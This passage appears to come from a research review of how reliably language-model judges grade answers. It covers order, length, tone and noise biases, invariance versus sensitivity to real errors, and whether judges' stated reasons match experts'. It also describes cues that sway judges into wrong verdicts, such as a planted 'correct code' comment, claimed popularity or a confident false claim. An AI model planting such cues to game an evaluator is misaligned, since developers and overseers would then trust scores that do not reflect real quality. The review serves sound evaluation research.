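The correlations are smaller than we would expect from random verdicts. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce values around 0.02 in either direction, but the 21 published values are all between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The calculation probably would have hidden any real relationship. For example, if the researchers pooled verdicts from both answer orders without also reversing the length difference, the correlations from the two orders would cancel out.

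Norman and colleagues may still be right that judges no longer reward padding much, but the correlations add little support for this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's rewriting test does support it, and doesn't have the same problem because the researchers changed the length themselves.

Their measure of position bias is more informative. They ran each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen had this bias even though it repeated its verdicts on reruns more reliably than any other judge (reliability 0.992).

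Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 had a position bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. But Norman and colleagues had suppressed GPT-5.4's reasoning, and it might have done better with it on. Order also mattered more on harder items. When the answers swapped places, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs but 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs.

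Lukassen and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, and swapping the order of the answers hardly changed their verdicts.

The same study tested eight typed decision models, which are faster and cheaper because they return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Most are language models adapted for this purpose. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and each was biased in at least three of 12 tests. Several were more likely to choose an answer if the prompt included a claim that most people liked it or that a famous model had written it. The prompts that misled these models also tended to mislead the ordinary judges.

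Emotional tone had the largest effect on the decision models. When the researchers rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Part of this drop may be justified, because both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite could easily remove that advantage.

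Newer judges also seem less affected by messy text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added typos and slang to 3,822 answers about situations that invite stereotypes, and removed punctuation. Judges had to decide whether each answer pointed to one of two people or to neither. At a realistic level of noise, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, changed between 4% and 12% of its verdicts, depending on the type of noise. GPT-5.4 changed about 2%, and Gemma 4 12B, released in June 2026, changed less than 2%. GPT-5.4 might change at least as many verdicts if it were simply rerun on the same text, since GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran it twice on the same items. The older judges in the noise study were also small, so the improvement might come from size rather than age.

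Even a small share of changed verdicts can distort a result if the changes go in one direction. In Ryu and colleagues' study, noise turned neutral verdicts into biased ones up to 120 times as often as the reverse.

Progress therefore depends on the cue. The latest judges are much less sensitive to answer order than earlier ones, and seem less sensitive to small edits to the text. But Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, still changed correct verdicts in response to a confident false claim.

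### Does agreement depend on the cue?

These experiments show that adding a cue can change a judge's verdicts, but not that the judge's agreement with people on ordinary items depends on that cue. For example, ELI5 answers don't normally come with a label naming an expert author, so GPT-4o's preference for experts can't explain why it agrees with people on unlabelled answers.

A cue can also change a judge's verdicts substantially while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether programs were correct, using 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each of five programming languages. They then added the comment "correct code" to the top of each program. On Python, this made GPT-4o accept more programs of both kinds, so its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.2% on correct programs and fell from 63.1% to 51.0%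 on incorrect ones. Because these changes partly offset each other, its average accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%.

A cue can explain a judge's agreement with people only if it occurs in the label set, it helps predict the human labels, and the judge uses it. Apologies could meet all three conditions in safety data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a label set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. High agreement on such a set can't show whether the judge recognizes safe answers or just apologies.

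To test directly whether agreement depends on a cue such as apologies, a developer can delete the apologies from every answer, rerun the judge, and compare its new verdicts with human labels. People would have to relabel at least a sample, because the apologies may have influenced them too. If agreement fell sharply, much of the original agreement had depended on apologies. If it stayed the same, the original agreement didn't depend on them, even if adding an apology strongly affects the judge's verdicts. The drop can't exceed the share of items that contain an apology, so if that share is 5%, agreement can fall by at most five percentage points, as long as the other items and their labels stay the same.

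Answer order is the easiest cue to remove, because shuffling the answers is enough. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the answers in an older set of bias tests, where the better answer always came first. A judge that simply preferred the first answer would have looked accurate on the original version.

Length is harder to remove, because a shorter answer usually contains less. Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid this problem by removing a representation of length from the judges' activations. The judges' agreement with people stayed the same, so it did not depend on that representation.

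Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to remove the effect of length statistically, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to a reference model's, and developers could raise their scores by making answers longer. The researchers fitted a regression model to the judge's preferences, with the difference in length as one predictor, and used it to estimate how often each chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. The adjusted rankings matched human votes on Chatbot Arena more closely than the original ones did.

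In that case, relying on length had lowered the judge's agreement with people, not produced it. But the comparison used rankings of whole chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have agreed with people on individual pairs of equally long answers. And if a chatbot's answers are longer because they include useful detail, the adjustment can remove some of the credit for that detail along with the length bias.

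## Do verdicts change when the substance changes?

A judge that calls every answer acceptable would pass every cue test, because adding an apology or a fake citation would never change its verdict. Apologies hardly changed the safety verdicts of Command R Plus. This may be because the verdicts depended on the harm in each answer, or because very little in the text affected them. To find out which, a researcher also has to make edits that should change the verdict and check whether they do.

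### Invariance and substance sensitivity

Chen and colleagues measure the two properties separately, using two groups of edits. Control edits leave the correct verdict as it was, while substance edits change it. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on an item and J(x′) is its verdict on the edited version, then

invariance, S = share of control edits for which J(x′) = J(x)

substance sensitivity, R = share of substance edits for which J(x′) ≠ J(x)

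A perfect judge has S = 1 and R = 1. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Every combination in between is also possible, because S and R come from different edits, and a judge's response to new formatting doesn't limit its response to a wrong number. So evidence that newer judges are less affected by answer order and typos doesn't show that they are better at catching errors.

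R also differs from the true positive rate. A judge that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 but an R of 0.

Averaging S and R into a single score doesn't work, because a judge that never changes its verdict would get 0.5, the same as a judge that tosses a coin each time. Comparing R with 1 − S, the share of control edits that changed the verdict, is more useful. If the two are equal, the judge responds to a change in substance no more than to an irrelevant one. The comparison also helps show when changed verdicts are due to randomness. A judge that changes 20% of its verdicts on a plain rerun will have an R of at least about 0.2 even if the substance edits have no effect.

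Comparing judges by R alone is also misleading because many judges return a score, and the cut-off that turns scores into verdicts affects both S and R. Suppose judge A has S = 0.95 and R = 0.40 at one cut-off, and S = 0.80 and R = 0.60 at another, while judge B has S = 0.80 and R = 0.55. A is better when both judges have S = 0.80, but a developer who ran A only at its first cut-off would conclude that B is more sensitive. Chen and colleagues therefore ask every judge for a graded score, apply the cut-offs themselves, and compare judges at cut-offs where S is at least 0.90.

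### Overstating a scientific claim

The experiment tested whether judges respond when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, either by covering more cases than the evidence does or by being stated with more certainty than the evidence allows.

Suppose researchers gave a drug with food to 40 older women after knee surgery. Most of the women reported less pain, but the study had no comparison group. A fair summary would be: "When taken with food, the drug often appeared to ease pain in older women after knee surgery." Changing "often" to "always" widens the claim to cases where the drug didn't help. Changing "appeared to ease" to "eased" keeps the same cases but makes the claim stronger than the evidence supports, since the pain might have faded without the drug.

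The table shows all seven types of edit applied to this invented claim. The percentages are Chen and colleagues' results for real claims, averaged over seven judges.

| Type of edit | Change to the example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Widens: stronger quantifier | "often" becomes "always" | 44.5% |
| Widens: neighbouring domain | "knee surgery" becomes "knee or heart surgery" | 44.5% |
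| Widens: single result as a general fact | "appeared" becomes "appears" | 35.8% |
| Widens: larger population | "older women" becomes "adults" | 29.9% |
| Strengthens: no condition | "When taken with food" disappears | 37.9% |
| Strengthens: intensifier | "ease" becomes "markedly ease" | 23.5% |
| Strengthens: no hedge | "appeared to ease" becomes "eased" | 21.0% |

Control edits, which changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses, changed 5.5% of verdicts.

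One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them, but people decided whether each edit made the claim go too far. In an earlier version, the checking model made that decision. It rejected all 12 of the strengthening edits that the researchers examined, each time describing the change but calling it unimportant. Keeping that procedure would have limited the test to edits that a model could already detect.

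Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs. A majority said that 246 of the 288 substance edits had the intended effect. The researchers kept those, along with 96 of the 190 control edits.

The table shows how seven judges from other model families did on these edits.

| Judge | S | R | R, widened claims | R, strengthened claims |
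|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
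| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

All seven judges had high invariance, each keeping its verdict on 87 to 94 of the 96 control edits, but their substance sensitivity ranged from only 0.093 to 0.561. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive, kept its verdict on 108 of the 246 claims that people said had become overstated. It also gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. This randomness can't explain most of its sensitivity, because it would also have changed verdicts on the control edits, and only 8% of those verdicts changed.

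Every judge responded more often to widened claims than to strengthened ones, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was negligible. The average gap was 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19. It grows to about 16 points if we count deleted conditions as widening. Deleting "when taken with food", for example, arguably widens a claim, because the claim then also covers people who took the drug on an empty stomach.

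Chen and colleagues suggest that hedges are easy to notice when present, but deleting one is hard to detect because the remaining sentence is fluent and confident, with no sign that anything is missing. A test of AI peer reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) fits this explanation. Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions.

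### How far the result goes

These seven judges were mostly small or cheap models, so their average is weak evidence about the strongest judges available now. The experiment also lacks a human baseline. The annotators compared the two sentences side by side, which makes a missing hedge easy to spot, while the judges apparently graded each sentence separately. The researchers kept only the substance edits that most annotators had recognized. A person who graded the sentences one at a time would probably have missed some of these edits too.

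A judge's grade may also change without changing its verdict. If deleting a hedge lowers a claim's grade from 8 to 6 and the cut-off is 5, the verdict stays the same. Some judges also used so few distinct grades that they had hardly any possible cut-offs. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, so it might have been more sensitive with finer grades and a cut-off that put S closer to 0.90.

The invariance figures leave out length, the best-known surface cue. The researchers tried two types of control edit meant to make a sentence longer without changing its claim, but dropped both because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the edits had succeeded. Part of the problem was that the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. After the researchers filtered these out, one annotator still thought that describing something more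 precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The judges might have had a lower S if the test had included length.

Two other statements in the paper are predictions. The abstract says that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on how widely and how strongly it states its claims, but the body of the paper says this was not measured. The researchers also planned to test whether combining several judges raises S without raising R, but they did not run the test.

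A judge can have low sensitivity to changes in substance and still show high agreement with the labels if few of the labeled pairs differ only in substance. For example, it could match almost every label in such a set even if deleting a hedge never changed its verdict.

### Earlier tests with both kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured judges' sensitivity before, but there were precedents. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write flawed versions of good answers, and other altered versions that should have scored the same as the originals.

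A year later, Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, applied both kinds of edit to 133 AI papers. They made 391 edits that damaged a paper's logic, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause, removing the conditions on a finding or weakening a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. Another 540 edits changed only things like spelling, layout or use of the passive voice. Automatic reviewers, including ones based on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed every version.

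Damaging the logic had no significantly greater effect than the neutral edits on the reviewers' scores, the tone of their reviews or how much they discussed soundness. To check that the test could detect a competent reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych simulated one that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and the test detected the difference easily.

The reviewers may still have caught some flaws. Their reviews varied a lot even after neutral edits, which could hide a small effect. A review also covers a whole paper, so one damaged finding may not affect the overall score much. But a developer who tested only the damaged papers could have mistaken the variation in reviews for a response to the flaws.

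### Reversing the answer or the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) made much larger changes than removing a hedge. They used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by clinicians. They had found that a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. This could mean that some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, so they tested directly whether the verdicts depended on the answers.

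For each of about 500 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each answer. In 37.7% of 493 pairs, it passed the answer meant to satisfy the criterion and failed the other. It did the reverse in 17.8% of pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%, according to the published counts (the figure in the paper's text is 39.6%).

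Those backward verdicts reveal a weakness in R, which counts a change in either direction as a success. By that definition the judge's sensitivity would be 55.6%, although about a third of the changes went the wrong way. Researchers who report R should also report how many changes went the right way.

The same counts show that the judge passed 59% of the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5-7B may be a poor judge, but Mistral-7B, also a small, old model, may often have failed to write the kind of answer requested. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and acknowledge that faulty answers and ambiguous criteria may have contributed to the result.

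They also kept the answer fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. This is weaker evidence than the first result, even though it looks worse. In most of the remaining cases, the judge decided that the answer violated both the original criterion and its reversal, which can be correct. If the original requires the right dose and the reversal requires a wrong dose, an answer that gives no dose violates both. Finding that an answer satisfies both is a clearer mistake, and the judge made it in 0.8% of cases for Gemma and 3.1% for Llama.

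### Stronger judges and safety policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports more encouraging results for safety judges, which read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written policy. Weng, Feng and Xie kept the agent's actions the same and edited the policy. In the substance test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for instance by forbidding only "clear and significant" violations instead of any violation. In the control test, they reworded the policy or moved its exceptions elsewhere, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same.

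The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. The figures for equivalent wording are in excess of the changes on a plain rerun.

| Judge | Strict to lenient policy | Equivalent wording, excess | Plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

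Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, did well. It responded strongly to the lenient policy, and equivalent wording changed no more of its verdicts than a rerun did.

Weng and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but their numbers don't support this. The lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, while the most disruptive equivalent edit, moving the exceptions, changed at most 9.1% beyond the rerun rate. They also call GPT-5.6 Sol "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases with an equivalent policy. Since those edits changed no more of its verdicts than reruns did, these changes look like ordinary randomness.

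The substance test is also easier than Chen and colleagues' test, because a judge can follow a lenient policy by passing more records without working out which ones deserve it. A judge can also change too many verdicts. Each record had human labels under a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for half of the main sample. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix, about half of the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek would then have changed too many, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini too few.

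Strong general-purpose models do worse when the substance is a mathematical proof. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) pairs correct formal proofs with incorrect ones. When the wrong proof differed only slightly from the correct one, Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 46% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 26%. Random choices should be right half the time, so scores this low suggest that the models often declared a tie or favoured one position. Either way, they couldn't reliably tell the proofs apart. A proof checker can, so developers don't need an AI judge here, but AI judges may also miss small errors in informal arguments that no program can check.

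### Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

A judge can also miss an error because its rubric never mentions the relevant fact. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error into a copy of each. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

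On all three benchmarks, the most common result was the same score for the original and the altered answer. HealthBench did best, but its AUROC was only 0.599 when the researchers compared each original with its own altered copy.

Using stronger judges didn't solve the problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common result. The researchers mainly blame the rubrics. If no criterion mentions the dose, an answer that recommends a hundred times the correct amount can still satisfy every criterion. A judge that gives it full marks has applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits part of what it is meant to measure.

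An experiment on a separate set of medical questions supports this explanation. Some of its rubrics contained many criteria about specific facts. When the researchers removed those criteria, the share of tied scores on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Adding criteria helps only with errors that someone has anticipated. Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for each of their 13 error types. Using the one for invented evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of those errors, but it also often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

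They then tried a fact-checker that searches for evidence on each claim in an answer. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, it flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been justified, but nobody checked whether the claims were wrong, so it's unclear how much of the 78% comes from recognizing errors and how much from flagging so many claims.

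## When a judge and an expert agree, do they give the same reasons?

A judge can flag a faulty answer without identifying what is wrong with it. One way to check is to compare the judge's rationale with an expert's reasons for the same verdict. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical advice in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. They asked whether chatbots' answers to patients were complete, meaning that nothing was left out that could harm the patient by its absence.

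The study tested three judges: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini, and OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. Each judge used three rubrics: a three-point scale for how serious the omissions were, a five-point scale of potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question. The answers came from MedExpert, where clinicians had listed the omissions in 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and from 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

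When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge named all or nearly all of the omissions the clinician had identified in 24.6% of cases, some of them in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. The judge could list extra omissions without penalty.

In one case, a clinician and the judge gave similar scores, 50% and 60%, to an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician marked it down because it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge marked it down for lacking advice on when to stop and seek care, for instance after painful contractions, and on conditions such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure) that make lifting unsafe. A developer who used the judge's rationale to improve the answer would still leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

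### Better F1 without better judgment

The judges were also bad at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding a setup where the judge and the reference labels used the same checklist. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them little or no work.

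DeLucia and colleagues then added clinician-labelled examples to the prompt, along with instructions to search for missing information. This greatly improved F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged answers that are incomplete.

The table shows the results for the three-point scale on HealthBench. In the last row is a hypothetical judge that calls every answer incomplete.

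| Judge | F1, no examples | F1, with examples | AUROC, no examples | AUROC, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Flags everything | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The hypothetical judge has the best F1 because 77% of these answers were incomplete. A real judge can therefore raise its F1 just by flagging more answers, and this is mostly what happened. Across both scales and both datasets, the examples raised F1 by 0.26 on average and AUROC by only 0.02. Llama's AUROC rose by 0.10 in the table, although DeLucia and colleagues write that AUROC stayed flat in all cases.

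The examples did change the judges' rationales, helping them notice omissions but not recognize which ones mattered. On the three-point scale, when judges wrongly passed an incomplete answer, they showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 77% of cases without examples and 50% with them. The share of cases in which they noticed the omission but dismissed it as minor rose by the same 27 points.

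### How much overlap should we expect?

When the judge and the clinician both gave an "incomplete" verdict, the judge named at least some of the clinician's concerns in about 70% of cases and nearly all of them in 24.6%. These results don't support DeLucia and colleagues' conclusion that most of the shared verdicts were coincidental.

Most of the reference reasons also came partly from a model, because GPT-4.1 decided which of the clinicians' criteria each HealthBench answer met. Based on the published true positive rates, about 85% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts were on HealthBench. A clinician found the omissions directly in the answer for only the other 15% or so.

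DeLucia and colleagues say they excluded the set-up with the shared checklist from their analysis of reasons, but they apparently included it. The published counts add up to 27,135 verdicts, and the other set-ups could have produced at most 23,472 (12 × 1,281 + 15 × 540). Reasons should match more often when the judge uses the clinicians' own criteria, so the true overlap in the other set-ups may be below 24.6%.

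DeLucia and colleagues also used GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, to label whether the reasons matched. They put hand-labelled examples in its prompt but don't report how often its labels agreed with people's.

The biggest gap is that nobody compared one clinician's reasons with another's. Suppose an answer has five equally serious omissions, and two competent clinicians each mention two of them at random. They will name the same two in 10% of cases, share one in 60% and share none in 30%. Judged by how often their reasons overlap, the clinicians would look no better than the AI judges, even though everything they said was correct.

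No study seems to provide the missing baseline, but a few come close. In *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), medical experts decided whether a summary had left out a given fact and how important that fact was. Kappas between the experts were moderate to high. This task is easier than DeLucia and colleagues' because the experts didn't have to think of the missing fact themselves. Two clinicians might agree that a warning is missing once someone points it out, even if only one of them would have mentioned it unprompted.

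*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied physicians' verdicts, not their reasons. It attributes 81.8% of the variance in those verdicts to the particular case and very little to differences between physicians. Physicians were also more likely to disagree when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied. If their verdicts depend this much on the case, one clinician's list of omissions is an unreliable standard for judging anyone else's.

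Experts also miss things. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) rechecked parts of MedExpert answers where an AI judge and the original annotators disagreed about factual errors. When only the judge had flagged a passage, medical experts agreed with the judge 78% of the time. The recheck didn't cover omissions, but some of the extra omissions that DeLucia and colleagues' judges listed may also have been real. The judge's concerns about preeclampsia and contractions, for example, sound reasonable.

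So the 24.6% shows that judges and experts often reach the same verdict for different reasons, but it doesn't show that the judges' reasons were worse than a second clinician's would have been. The low AUROC is stronger evidence against these judges, though it depends on the same reference labels.

### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Comparing judges with one another partly avoids the missing baseline problem, because every judge is scored against the same incomplete list of expert reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took comparisons of chatbot answers that experts had explained in writing, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Nineteen models judged the same pairs of answers and listed five reasons each. Another model counted how many of the expert's points each judge had found, matching each reason to at most one point.

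Even the best judges found only about 40% of the experts' points. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer points. In one example, the user wanted short advertisements, of up to 100 characters, for something called "Tips". Both models chose the better answer. O3 identified that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. O3-mini preferred the better answer because its heading labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters and because it used emoji.

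Wang and colleagues also trained judges in two ways. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the judges' reasons got worse, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also required the experts' reasons, the judges scored 6 to 9 points higher on JudgeBench than those trained on verdicts alone. This suggests that good reasons help a judge on new material, although the experts' explanations also gave these judges more information to learn from.

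Another solution is to plant the flaw, so that the right reason is known in advance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o write 2,092 pairs of answers in which the worse one contained a single error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing condition. Seven judges compared the answers and explained their choices. When a judge chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether its explanation identified the planted error.

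They did in 622 of 700 cases, or 89%. A human annotator reviewed 120 of Claude's decisions and disagreed with ten. In all ten, Claude had rejected a rationale that the annotator accepted, so it seems to have been too strict. Judges can therefore usually name the flaw when there is only one and they have a correct answer for comparison. DeLucia and colleagues' judges had to work out what was missing without seeing a better answer.

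When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correct verdict on a harder subset, its rationale identified the error 83.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The confidence intervals are 50–100% and 11–78%, which suggests samples of about six rationales for Pro and nine for Flash. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Li and colleagues call these scores exploratory.

Their results on omissions come from far more data. The table shows each judge's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the 523 pairs with a missing condition, and how often it was right on both an original pair and a version with the flawed answer padded to twice its length.

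| Judge | Overall | Missing conditions | Right with and without padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 95% | 51% |

The most accurate judge overall was the worst at choosing the answer that kept the condition, while the least accurate overall tied for best at this task. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on 139 harder pairs, although only 30 of those involved omissions. They conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge detects omissions.

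The last column suggests a possible explanation, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Deleting a condition usually makes an answer shorter, so a judge that prefers longer answers will choose the complete one even if it hasn't detected the omission. The judges that padding misled most often were also among the best on omissions, as we would expect if some of their correct verdicts were based on length. Most of the rationales that failed to identify the planted error also seem to have involved missing conditions or overstated claims, which both tend to shorten the text.

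### Reasoning about human rights cases

In law, the reasons for a decision matter as much as the decision. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model predicted whether the Court had found a violation and explained why. Three senior law students and three AI judges then rated how thoroughly the model had covered each step of the Court's reasoning.

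GPT-5.4 was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, but always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. The thoroughness of its reasoning barely correlated with whether its prediction was correct (0.08). The sample of 60 rated responses to 22 cases was too small to rule out a modest correlation.

One case was about a ban on sending photocopies and printouts to prisoners. The model wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the restriction unlawful. Under the Court's test, such a finding would have decided the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model went on to the remaining steps as if the question were still open. The Court accepted that the restriction was lawful, partly because neither side disputed this, which the model could not have known. The Court also found the restriction proportionate because prison staff could not reasonably check large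 numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, a practical point the model missed.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were reliable but not valid. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

However, the students agreed so little that no judge could have matched their average closely. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of a single student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and nothing can be expected to correlate with it at more than about 0.48. A fourth student would correlate with it at about 0.14, slightly less than any of the judges did. The students' ratings were mostly 4s and 5s, so there was little variation to predict. This comparison therefore can't show that the judges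 are invalid, though they may be.

### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

A rationale can support a verdict even when the verdict is wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer on five criteria, such as truthfulness and naturalness, and explained each choice. Twelve judges did the same.

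Mikhailov and colleagues showed some of the judges' rationales to people who couldn't see the answers. When the judge had disagreed with the original rater, these readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the rater's from only 2%. A developer who finds a few rationales convincing has therefore learned very little about whether the verdicts are right.

Comparing the rationales with the human explanations was more informative. When the verdicts matched, the rationales averaged 36 to 39 out of 100 on an automatic measure of how much of the human reasoning they covered, compared with 21 to 23 when the verdicts differed. Asking judges for rationales didn't reliably improve their verdicts. It raised the average macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts) by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed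 each criterion separately. Only one person labelled each pair, so this study has no human baseline either.

Two judges can also agree on the reasons and still reach different verdicts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. After they excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, while pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%.

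Nineteen judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All of them found one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. They differed in how much weight they gave each quality. In a small study with people, seven raters agreed on 92.8% of comparisons of individual qualities but only 57.6% of overall verdicts. The researchers had chosen the study's 21 cases because models disagreed on them.

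These averages overstate the judges' shared understanding because they leave out comparisons where either judge changed its decision when the answers swapped places, and because they include many attributes that are easy to see. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time (chance would be 50%), so many of their disagreements may be about facts rather than priorities.

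Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute by finding the weights that best predicted its overall verdicts. By this estimate, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. When the researchers replaced the judges' weights with ones fitted to reference labels, average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. But they caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not how it reaches a verdict internally.

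### What a stated reason can show

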